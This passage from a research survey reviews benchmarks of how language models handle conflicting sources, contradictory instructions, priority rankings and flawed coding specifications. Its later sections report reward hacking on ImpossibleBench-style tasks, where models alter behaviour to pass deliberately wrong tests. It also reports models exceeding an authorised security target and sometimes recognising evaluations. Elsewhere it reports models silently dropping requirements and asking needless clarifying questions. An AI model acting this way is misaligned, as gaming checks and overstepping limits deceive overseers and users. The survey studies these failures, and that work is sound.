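Qwen3-8B lost 64 points when the graph was false and only 10 when the text was false. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models asked for a direct answer tend to rely on short, explicit triples. A model that always copied the graph would score close to zero when the graph was false and very well when the text was false. Qwen3-8B's score of 76.24 with false text therefore mostly reflects which source it relies on, and is poor evidence that it can detect false text. Readers can see this only by comparing the two settings.

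The scoring also penalises models that report the conflict. A reply that lists both the right and the wrong answers has perfect recall but 50% precision, so it gets an F1 of 66.7, and it scores zero on the benchmark's other measure, which requires an exact match. Yet neither source is marked as false. The prompt includes a warning that the evidence may conflict, but a model can identify the true source only from its own knowledge or from accidental features of the writing. If it doesn't know where Nixon died, the honest reply is to give both cities.

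This helps to explain why larger models do worse on some tests and better on others. Knowing more facts lowers a model's score when the altered text counts as correct, as it does in Longpre and colleagues' measure, by which larger versions of T5 did worse. It raises the score when the truth counts as correct. With a false graph, for example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 46.83 and the 8-billion one 36.82.

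The preference for the graph also varies with source order and prompting. When the graph was false, Qwen3-8B's score differed by almost 20 points depending on which source came first. Asking models to reason step by step improved exact-match scores for 11 of the 12 models when the graph was false, but weaker models did worse when the text was false. In the Nixon example, the false passage placed the death in Los Angeles. GPT-4o listed both cities when asked directly, but when it reasoned first, it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed.

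Zhao and colleagues propose a two-stage prompt called XoT. The model first lists every candidate answer with a short explanation, without judging them, and then compares the explanations and chooses.

| Model | False graph, before | False graph, with XoT | False text, before | False text, with XoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.85 | 46.07 | 76.24 | 55.35 |
| GPT-4o | 54.39 | 63.31 | 70.43 | 63.68 |

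XoT raised Qwen3-8B's score by 24.22 points in one setting and lowered it by 20.89 in the other, so its average rose by less than two points. GPT-4o's average rose by about one. On these questions, XoT mainly removed the models' preference for the graph and didn't make them much better at finding the truth. It helped more on a separate set of 430 questions that require both sources, where GPT-4o gained 10.02 points when the graph was false and 5.87 when the text was false.

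### Evidence replaced, halved or negated

A single passage can also contain a conflict. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with several versions of the same evidence, and asked for an answer and a level of confidence. The "conflicting" version replaced every sentence with a false counterpart. The "incomplete" version kept about half the sentences. The "contradictory" version kept every sentence and added the negations of half of them. The table gives accuracy and average stated confidence as percentages.

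| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5, accuracy | GPT-3.5, confidence | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 92.5 |
| Original | 84.1 | 94.3 | 91.5 | 98.6 |
| Replaced | 57.2 | 82.7 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| Halved | 77.0 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 94.8 |
| Original plus negations | 84.7 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 97.7 |

Both models were less accurate with replaced evidence than with no evidence. Halving the evidence removed part of its benefit, and adding the negations had almost no effect. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.5%, a difference of two questions out of 200, and its confidence in its answers remained near-total.

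Kim and colleagues interpret the results through Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a probability. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H), and counts against it if P(H | E) < P(H). They argue that models follow the first rule but apply the second inconsistently, because false evidence significantly lowered stated confidence only in GPT-4o.

Bayes's rule applies to confidence in the same hypothesis, H, before and after the evidence arrives. The test does not quite match this, because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer may have changed. On arithmetic problems with false working substituted, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74.0% to 93.1%. The model probably adopted the false working and became confident in a new, wrong answer. If so, it failed to doubt the source, but it did not violate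 Bayes's rule.

Kim and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that models can filter out the false sentences. The models did find the right answers, but they could answer about 70% of the questions without evidence, so they may have just recognised the true sentences. The models' confidence is harder to justify when the passage contradicts half of its own claims. *RefusalBench* would require the models to abstain if both versions seemed equally credible. Repeating the test with fictional facts would show whether the models can filter out false sentences without prior knowledge.

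### Disagreements taken from fact-checking

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, looked for real disagreements in two fact-checking datasets, one on climate and one on health, where some claims come with evidence on both sides. Annotators confirmed that the evidence conflicted, wrote questions that would bring out the conflict, listed the answers and marked which pairs of answers could not both be true. The researchers also replaced each evidence sentence with the longer passage it came from.

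The NatConfQA benchmark has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without, and averages about six passages per question. A third worker checked 40 questions and agreed with 92% of the pairs marked as conflicting. A good reply gives every answer and makes clear which ones conflict. Conflict recall is the share of marked pairs that a reply presents as conflicting.

Under an ordinary prompt, recall ranged from 37.8% for GPT-4o to 67.8% for OpenAI's o3. Adding one sentence that told the model to point out conflicts raised recall for all eight models, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The sentence helped less on questions where only some of the answers conflicted, raising average recall from 46.0% to 53.3%. On questions without conflicts, it slightly lowered answer quality, by up to 5.5 points of F1.

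The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are, because it asked for a concise, one-sentence answer, which leaves little room to explain a dispute. The automatic judge also seems lenient. On a small sample, a human judge put both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.7% under the ordinary prompt, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

Half of a sample of 160 replies contained an error, and a human annotator sorted the errors into four types.

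| Error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one answer | 42% | Sources give Antarctica's ice as growing by 82 gigatonnes a year and as shrinking by 220. The reply gives only the first. |
| Generalising | 17% | Sources give a temperature rise of 0.45°C and of 0.8°C. The reply is "between 0.45 to 0.8". |
| Inventing a resolution | 13% | The reply assigns 0.45°C to the years before 1945 and 0.8°C to the years after. |
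| Not answering | 5% | Asked how fast Greenland is losing ice, the model replies that Greenland is a large, icy landmass. |

A test with a planted contradiction and one correct answer would not separate these errors. It would give credit for choosing one answer whenever the model chose the right one, and might count the second and third types as wrong without distinguishing them. An invented resolution is arguably the most harmful error, because the reader has no reason to suspect that the sources disagree.

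Some of NatConfQA's conflict labels are unconvincing. For example, the two reference answers to the Greenland question, "between 200 and 300" gigatonnes a year and "approximately 220", are compatible. A reply that gave both without describing a dispute would be correct, but NatConfQA would count it as a missed conflict.

### Scoring an answer against each source

Common factuality scores combine all the sources, so a claim passes if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) designed *ConflictScore* to detect answers that present a disputed claim as settled. A model splits the answer into claims. For each claim, it labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.

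Suppose a model answers "The ferry runs all year and carries cars" from three documents:

| Document | "Runs all year" | "Carries cars" |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Supports | Supports |
| Travel guide | Supports | Irrelevant |
| Harbour notice | Contradicts | Irrelevant |

The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims that have both a supporting and a contradicting document. Here it is 1/2. The second, CS-R, measures how much of the evidence is on the other side. If D⁺ and D⁻ are the sets of supporting and contradicting documents, each claim receives

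|D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

and CS-R is the average. The claims receive 1/3 and 0, so CS-R is 1/6. Lower is better on both scores.

A better answer would be that the ferry carries cars, and that it runs all year according to the timetable and the guide but stops in January according to the harbour notice. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. If the sentence about the schedule isn't split into separate claims, all three documents count as supporting it and both scores fall to 0.

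But the model that extracts the claims might split that sentence into "runs all year" and "stops in January". The documents disagree on both parts, which would receive 1/3 and 2/3. With the undisputed claim about cars included, CS-C becomes 2/3 and CS-R becomes 1/3, so the balanced answer scores worse than the overconfident one.

This may have happened in Liu and colleagues' own experiment, in which three models wrote reports from 100 sets of conflicting web pages. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. The researchers suspect that the instructions produced more single-source statements, each of which counts as taking a side. Since a much shorter instruction worked well on NatConfQA, the small effect here probably reflects the score as much as the models.

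The researchers also used the score to revise answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When they told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite which of its claims the sources contradicted and had it answer again, its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. When they instead gave it general advice to focus on the evidence, its accuracy rose to 86.8%. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because four of the retrieved documents described chewing it as illegal. The score gives every document equal weight, so an error repeated across documents looks better supported.

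### Planted and real conflicts give different results

Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets to test whether the method can detect conflicts at all. Each of its 2,293 items is a set of documents, and the task is to decide whether the set contains both support for a claim and evidence against it. About half the items come from ContraQA and MacNoise, which contain planted false statements. Another 651 involve different people or places with the same name. Only 434, from ConflictingQA, use web pages that take a position on contentious questions. The table gives F1 for detecting conflicts, as a percentage.

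| Model | ContraQA (planted) | MacNoise-NQ (planted) | MacNoise-TQA (planted) | ConflictingQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.1 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.8 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 97.2 |

Gemini came first on all three planted sets and last on the real one. This is the most direct evidence here that models can rank differently on the two kinds of conflict, but it covers only three models, and some of the gaps are small. The labels for the real set came from cases where GPT-4 and an earlier Claude model agreed, which may favour their successors. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's errors and attributed 28 to incorrect labels.

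The models also made different errors on the two datasets. On the 374 ContraQA items without a conflict, the three models raised one false alarm in total. On the 79 such items in ConflictingQA, they raised 13, 23 and 11 respectively. The ContraQA items were easier because they paired one supporting document with two documents about unrelated questions. The real pages in ConflictingQA discuss the same subject even when they don't conflict, and they often mention views their writers don't share.

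Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the effects of planted and real evidence on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They collected 5,490 pairs, each matching a fact-checked claim with a piece of evidence, mostly retrieved from the web. They measured how much the evidence shifted a model's verdict as a share of the largest possible shift in that direction. For example, if a model's probability for "true" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the shift is half of the possible 0.4.

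Planted evidence against a claim often made the models less inclined to accept what the evidence showed, but real evidence seldom did. Planted evidence in favour of a claim also influenced the models more than real evidence did. Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic datasets exaggerate both effects. About half of the real evidence was insufficient or took no clear stance, and the planted datasets leave out such evidence.

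They also describe clashes with the model's training as rare in real data, which is an overstatement. Among supporting evidence, Llama's prior verdict clashed with 58% of the real items, compared with 97% of those in one planted dataset.

Comparing ConflictQA with NatConfQA is less informative, because the two benchmarks reward different replies. On ConflictQA, GPT-4o was among the best models at choosing the true answer when the graph was false, but it had the lowest conflict recall on NatConfQA. It may be good at choosing between conflicting sources but poor at reporting the conflict. Tests with planted contradictions are useful for finding which source a model prefers, because the researcher can move the false statement from one source to the other. They are a weak guide to how a model will handle ordinary search results.

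### Conflicts to resolve and conflicts to report

Real sources sometimes disagree about a question that has a settled answer. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) retrieved Google results for 458 queries and had experts categorize why the results differed, if they did. They scored whether a model's reply suited the reason. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, first with an ordinary prompt and then when told the correct category. Cattan and colleagues combined the scores for outdated and false sources.

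| Reason for the difference | Example | Suitable reply | Ordinary prompt | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real conflict | "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer plainly | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Scope | The biggest airport, by area or by passengers | Give each answer with its scope | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | How many people have visited the space station | Use the current, reliable figure | 74.2% | 80.3% |
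| Opinion or unsettled research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |

The model was much worse at describing open disagreements than at anything else. It tended to present only one view or favour one heavily. Yet it often hedged when a single answer was available. It could usually reply suitably once told the category, but identifying the category was hard, and the best model classified only 65.3% of cases correctly. Even so, when Gemini had to name the category itself before replying, its score on open disagreements doubled to 73.3%. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories to test whether identifying the category requires a language model.

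Only 5 of the 458 cases involved misinformation, whereas 62 involved outdated sources. Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so a typical user would see different proportions. Even so, most of the tests above that plant contradictions do so by inserting false statements, the rarest cause of disagreement in this collection.

NatConfQA makes the opposite simplification by treating every marked conflict as one to report. One of its questions is whether greenhouse gases increase the Earth's temperature, with "yes" and "no" as conflicting answers. A careful reader would answer yes, because the evidence is overwhelming, and might add that one passage disputes it. Presenting the two sides as equals would satisfy the benchmark but mislead the person asking. The two temperature rises, 0.45°C and 0.8°C, might also be compatible if they cover different periods. In that case,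 the best reply would state the period for each figure, provided the dates came from the passages.

Contrast sets could test this judgement. Suppose two documents give different populations for the same town. If one is dated 2010 and the other 2024, the model should give the later figure. If both are from 2024 but one includes the surrounding villages, it should give both figures and explain the difference. If one is an official census and the other an anonymous post, it should use the census. If neither has a date, a stated area or a known author, it should report that the sources disagree. The two numbers stay the same throughout, so a model that always picks one, or always reports a dispute, would fail the set.

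## Contradictory instructions and specifications

A model that finds two documents in conflict can report what each one claims. A conflict within a request is harder to handle, because the model has to act on the request. For example, no email can have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The model can ask which length the user wants, or pick one and say so. If it picks one without saying so, the user may never notice that the request was contradictory.

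### Conflicts that models find but do not mention

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds contradictory requests from 100 hand-written instructions for emails, stories, plans and similar tasks. GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style, then wrote up to nine more for each instruction, each contradicting an existing one. Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised any conflict that was open to dispute, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words followed by a demand to be "brief".

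Each of the 864 single-conflict requests consists of an instruction with one of the new constraints added to the end. The 100 unaltered instructions serve as the sound versions. The design lacks a control edit that adds a harmless sentence to the end of a sound version.

He and colleagues first asked each model whether a request contained conflicting constraints. They scored the replies with F1, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 67.1%. A model that always said yes would average about 66%, so the scores are less impressive than they look.

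Models with similar averages can also have opposite faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87.3% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.6%. Every conflict type shares the same 100 sound instructions, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from the published scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have flagged 26 of the sound instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine. But the newer model found every conflict between a required keyword and a required phrase, while the older one missed 53 out of 100.

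The models behaved differently when they only had to carry out the requests. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o mentioned none of them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but mentioned a conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a resolution and saying so in 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of requests with five or six. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 400.

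Su and Cardie found a similar gap with ambiguous questions, but the evidence here is stronger because annotators had removed the disputable conflicts, and the better models could find most of the remaining conflicts when asked.

When models chose between contradictory constraints without mentioning the conflict, they tended to follow the later one. Moving the new constraint ahead of the one it contradicted made models less likely to obey it. Favoring the later constraint is fairly reasonable because people often correct themselves as they go along, but when a user lists requirements in no particular order, a later requirement is not a correction.

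He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found. The table shows the percentage of requests for which models asked for clarification.

| Model | One conflict, ordinary prompt | One conflict, guiding prompt | No conflict, ordinary prompt | No conflict, guiding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 96 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 96 | 0 | 53 |
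| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 82 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 84 | 0 | 22 |

The prompt nearly eliminated GPT-4o's missed conflicts, but it also made the model question 40% of requests that contained no conflict. If one request in 20 contained a conflict, GPT-4o would ask roughly eight needless questions for every useful one. On the same conflict-free instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised 28 false alarms under this prompt and 9 when it only had to say whether a conflict existed. All these models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may balance missed conflicts against false alarms better.

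### Conflicts with a stated order of authority

Some conflicts have a correct answer because someone has stated in advance whose instruction takes priority. Developers already train models to rank instructions by the type of message they arrive in, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text returned by a tool. An agent may need finer distinctions, for example between the administrator and the ordinary members of a group chat.

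Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested models on conflicting instructions with up to 12 ranks of priority. Each instruction has a number, and the prompt explains that lower numbers take priority. If instruction 7 asks for two-space indentation and instruction 3 asks for four spaces, the program must use four spaces, and the model has no reason to ask which is wanted. The researchers assigned the numbers at random, so an instruction's position in the prompt doesn't indicate its rank.

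About half of the 853 tasks are short programming exercises from MBPP, each with 12 style instructions. Six of the 12 take precedence, and the program must follow all six and pass its tests. The remaining tasks are instructions for agents in 46 settings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the conflicting instructions for these tasks, and people checked a sample.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most tasks, 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. A single mistake fails the whole task, so a model can fail most tasks even if it resolves most conflicts correctly. For example, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks with its reasoning effort set to high. A model that followed each of six instructions 92% of the time, with independent errors, would do about as well.

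Zhang and colleagues found evidence that conflicts themselves lower accuracy. They made three versions of the programming tasks, with no conflicts, four conflicts and up to 11 conflicts, and kept the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons between one version and the next, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 points overall. The versions with more conflicts also contained more instructions, so longer prompts may explain some of the loss.

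More reasoning caused false abstentions on Gu and Chen's logic questions, but it raised GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. The programming tasks always include an instruction that takes precedence, so a model has little reason to abstain.

Models were also sensitive to how the prompt expressed rank. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did about eight points worse on the programming tasks when the prompt replaced ranks with scores, where the higher score wins. Changing the scores by up to three while keeping their order changed the result on 3.7% to 17.1% of tasks, depending on the model, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models was almost the same in both formats.

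A model that handles two ranks of authority correctly may still fail with twelve. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 scored above 99% on ordinary tests of authority, but the later GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In those tests the developer always outranks the user, so the model doesn't have to work out a new ranking each time.

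### Programming tasks with a flawed description

A contradiction in a programming task seems easy to score, because tests can run the resulting code. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) used such tests on the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and the 974 in MBPP. GPT-4 wrote an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each task description.

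Five researchers then reviewed every version. They judged 85% of the descriptions natural and found the intended flaw in 93%. The team edited the rejected ones by hand, and the reviewers then accepted the whole set. This evidence is weaker because the reviewers knew which flaw to look for.

The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each of the four larger models wrote a program that passed all the original tests.

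| Benchmark | Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3 | 48.8 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 8.4 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.3 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
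| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.5 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 23.7 |
| MBPP | CodeLlama-34B | 37.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 17.7 |

These results are for older models, and today's models would do better on the originals. In this study, contradictions lowered the pass rate most for all seven models on both benchmarks, including three smaller models not shown here.

In a separate test, Larbi and colleagues asked the models to sort 600 descriptions, half of them flawed, into clear and unclear. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. No model exceeded 0.47 on either benchmark, and some fell slightly below 0. GPT-4 was best at naming the type of flaw, scoring 0.55 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP. Every model except the two DeepSeek models was best at recognising contradictions and worst at recognising ambiguity.

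Most models therefore recognised contradictions better than any other flaw, and contradictions also lowered their pass rates the most. The models may again have noticed a problem and carried on regardless, but the way the study scored the programs could instead explain the result.

### What a pass rate of 6.7% means

GPT-4's 6.7% is 11 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. The tests behind this figure came with the original descriptions and were not changed to match the altered ones. In one published example, the original task is to swap the case of every letter in a text.

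| Version | Description, in brief | Faithful result for "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Turn lowercase into uppercase and uppercase into lowercase | hELLO |
| Incomplete | The same, without the example or the function's name | hELLO |
| Ambiguous | Letters that "stand tall" should crouch, and the others should stand tall | hELLO |
| Contradictory | Capitalise lowercase letters and leave uppercase ones alone | HELLO |

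The "contradictory" description clearly describes a different task and contains no contradiction. A program that carries it out correctly will fail the original tests. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of flawed research plans, would exclude it under a labelling rule that requires two explicit, conflicting claims. The other two altered versions are hardly flawed either, since the "incomplete" one still states the whole operation and the "ambiguous" one has only one sensible reading.

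Other examples do contain a conflict. In one description, the program must return the n smallest items in a dataset, but also only one item. In another, it must return a text's length as a string, but the example shows a number. In both cases, a program can pass the original tests by ignoring the added demand. A program that follows it will usually fail, as will a reply that asks which demand matters more.

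So the 6.7% mostly measures how often GPT-4 ignored the altered part of the description and produced what the original author wanted. A higher score would not necessarily be better, because a model that scored 73.8% on the contradictory versions would be dropping part of the request, without saying so, almost every time it could solve the task. The figure shows that GPT-4 rarely fell back on the original task, but it is poor evidence about whether the model can handle contradictions.

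This may also explain why the flaw that models recognised most often lowered their test scores the most. An explicit change to the request is easy to detect, but a model that follows it will fail tests written for the old request. A fairer method would run separate tests for each conflicting demand and give credit to replies that point out the problem. This would distinguish models that followed the first demand, models that followed the second, and models that asked about the conflict.

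The pass rates for incomplete descriptions have the same fault to a lesser degree. One such description specifies only a function "to get items from a dataset", and a reader could not tell from this that the tests require the n smallest.

Larbi and colleagues also counted the types of error that stopped programs from running, and concluded that each flaw has its own pattern. Their figures don't support this well. They associate contradictions with NameError and ValueError, but the original descriptions produced a larger share of both, and contradictory descriptions produced the smallest share of ValueErrors. Some of the other patterns are based on fewer than 20 errors.

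Of the 3,114 errors, 83% were TypeErrors, which Python raises when, for example, a program calls a function with the wrong number of arguments. Many of these probably arose because the description did not specify the function's arguments, and the model's code expected different ones from those the tests used. Most failures on contradictory tasks, however, did not involve a crash. With contradictory descriptions, 89% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran but gave at least one wrong result, compared with 24% with the original descriptions.

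### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reverses this arrangement by altering the tests and leaving the description, or specification, unchanged. The model is instructed to put the specification first. A program that follows the specification should fail the altered tests, so a pass is meant to show that the model violated it, and the ideal pass rate is 0%.

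Claude Sonnet 4 made two altered versions of each task:

| Variant | Change to the tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | f(2) should be 4 |
| One-off | Replace one expected result with a wrong one | f(2) should be 5 |
| Conflicting | Keep the right result and add a wrong one | f(2) should be 4, and f(2) should be 5 |

The tests in the one-off variant are consistent with each other but contradict the specification. In the conflicting variant, the tests also contradict each other, so a model could spot the problem without reading the specification.

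In one task, the model must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the expected answer in the one-off test is three.

The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style problems, and 349 from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software from a bug report. Each task comes in both variants. Agents could see the tests and submit repeatedly, with feedback on which tests had failed.

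GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally passed more impossible tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models passed more often when the original task was easy, so difficulty alone does not cause them to break the specification.

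Pass rates on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The loosest of four prompts asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not try to make the code pass. GPT-5's pass rate was as high as 92% with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate dropped from above 85% to 33%. Scores on the original tasks did not differ significantly across the four prompts.

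Passing the tests means different things under these prompts. When a user asks for a program that both follows the specification and passes every test, the request is contradictory, and a model that passes the tests has met one of two explicit demands, though it should still have mentioned the conflict. Under the strictest prompt, the user has said what to do about a flawed test, so passing it is disobedience. The SWE-bench results above come from a similarly strict prompt.

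Zhong and colleagues gave models working on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks an explicit option to flag a task for a human, which ended the attempt. Offering this option had more effect than loosening the prompt.

| Model | Strict prompt | Looser prompt | Strict prompt with option to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | Much smaller change than for GPT-5 |

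The option to flag a task gave the models an action that ended it, whereas an agent without the option kept receiving reports of failed tests. It gave them no new permission, since the strict prompt had already told them to stop. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on these tasks from 33% to 38%. The option to flag also somewhat lowered scores on the original tasks, presumably because models sometimes flagged tasks that had nothing wrong with them.

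Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to almost none, but models also did worse on the original tasks. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to satisfy an unexpected test by accident.

### Faulty items among the impossible tasks

Any pass proves a violation only if every altered test is sound. Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench items by running the altered tests on the original repair and on the unrepaired code, and dropped any that either version passed. This removed tests that were too easy but could not remove broken test files, because a file that doesn't run fails both checks, just as a good impossible test does.

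In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used the benchmark a year later and found many such files. They excluded 54 (16%) of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 (19%) of the 348 conflicting ones. In these tasks, the altered file did not compile, used an undefined name when loaded, or lacked a file that the original tests had added. In each variant, only one of the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks was broken.

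If no agent could pass a broken item, the published SWE-bench rates are too low. Removing the 66 broken items would raise GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to about 67%. This is an upper estimate, since GPT-5 may have passed some of those items.

Other faults would make the published rates too high. A one-off edit contradicts the specification only if the specification determines the result that was changed. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a panel of judges flagged 23% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks as having tests stricter than the description. Suppose a bug report requires a function to raise an error but doesn't specify the wording. If the edit changes the wording that the test expects, a program that adopts the new wording breaks no stated requirement. The judges agreed only moderately well (kappa was 0.61), and a strict test matters only if the edit changes the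 unspecified detail.

One of the two examples that Zhong and colleagues use to illustrate the benchmark appears to be solvable, although conflicting edits should prevent this because no consistent program can return two different values for the same input. The task is to make an error message name the missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. The altered tests require the message to match both names, but each check only looks for a word somewhere in the message. A message that identified the missing attribute and also mentioned the property would therefore pass both.

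These faults affect the exact percentages more than the main finding. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% when it gained the option to flag. The tasks stayed the same, so ambiguous specifications cannot explain the drop.

### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic has its own set of impossible programming problems. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, cites a rate of 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 when the prompt asked the model to report any incorrect tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a later Anthropic report, gives rates of 45.0% for Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview when the prompt didn't warn against exploiting the tests. With a warning, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. The tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

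Similar differences between versions appear on ordinary tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted how many apparent passes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, involved a violation.

| Model | Apparent passes examined | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.1% |
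| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0.0% |

The two developers' models were tested on different tasks, so only comparisons within a developer are fair. For both developers, the rate rose steeply and then fell within a single generation or less, so a pass rate measured on one version is a poor guide to the next. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also imprecise, since no violations in 96 passes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%.

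Training can also raise the rate quickly. Khursheed and colleagues trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded exploiting the tests, and its pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible security task and may act only on an authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's system card cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

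## Reasoning problems and agent tasks with information removed

Some requests lack a necessary fact rather than making contradictory demands. Researchers produce them by taking a problem with a definite answer and deleting something the answer depends on. The original problem is the pivot of the contrast set, and because the researchers know which fact they deleted, they know what a good clarifying question would be about.

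### One missing number

Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now? Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use this problem to define underspecification exactly. Let x₀ be the number of eggs Janet started with, x₁ the number she ate, and y the number she has now. The problem supplies two facts:

y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1

So y = x₀ − 1, and y can't be determined without x₀. Asking how many eggs Janet started with gives the missing value. If the reply is 12, y is 11. Asking how many she ate wouldn't help, because the problem already states it.

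A set of variables is sufficient if knowing their values, together with the stated facts, fixes the target. The smallest sufficient set here is {x₀}, so the problem needs exactly one question. If Janet had also given some eggs to a neighbour, the smallest set would have two members, and answering either question would leave a one-question problem. Every problem that needs more questions therefore becomes a one-question problem before it is solved, and Li and colleagues argue that accuracy on one-question problems is an upper limit on accuracy for the rest.

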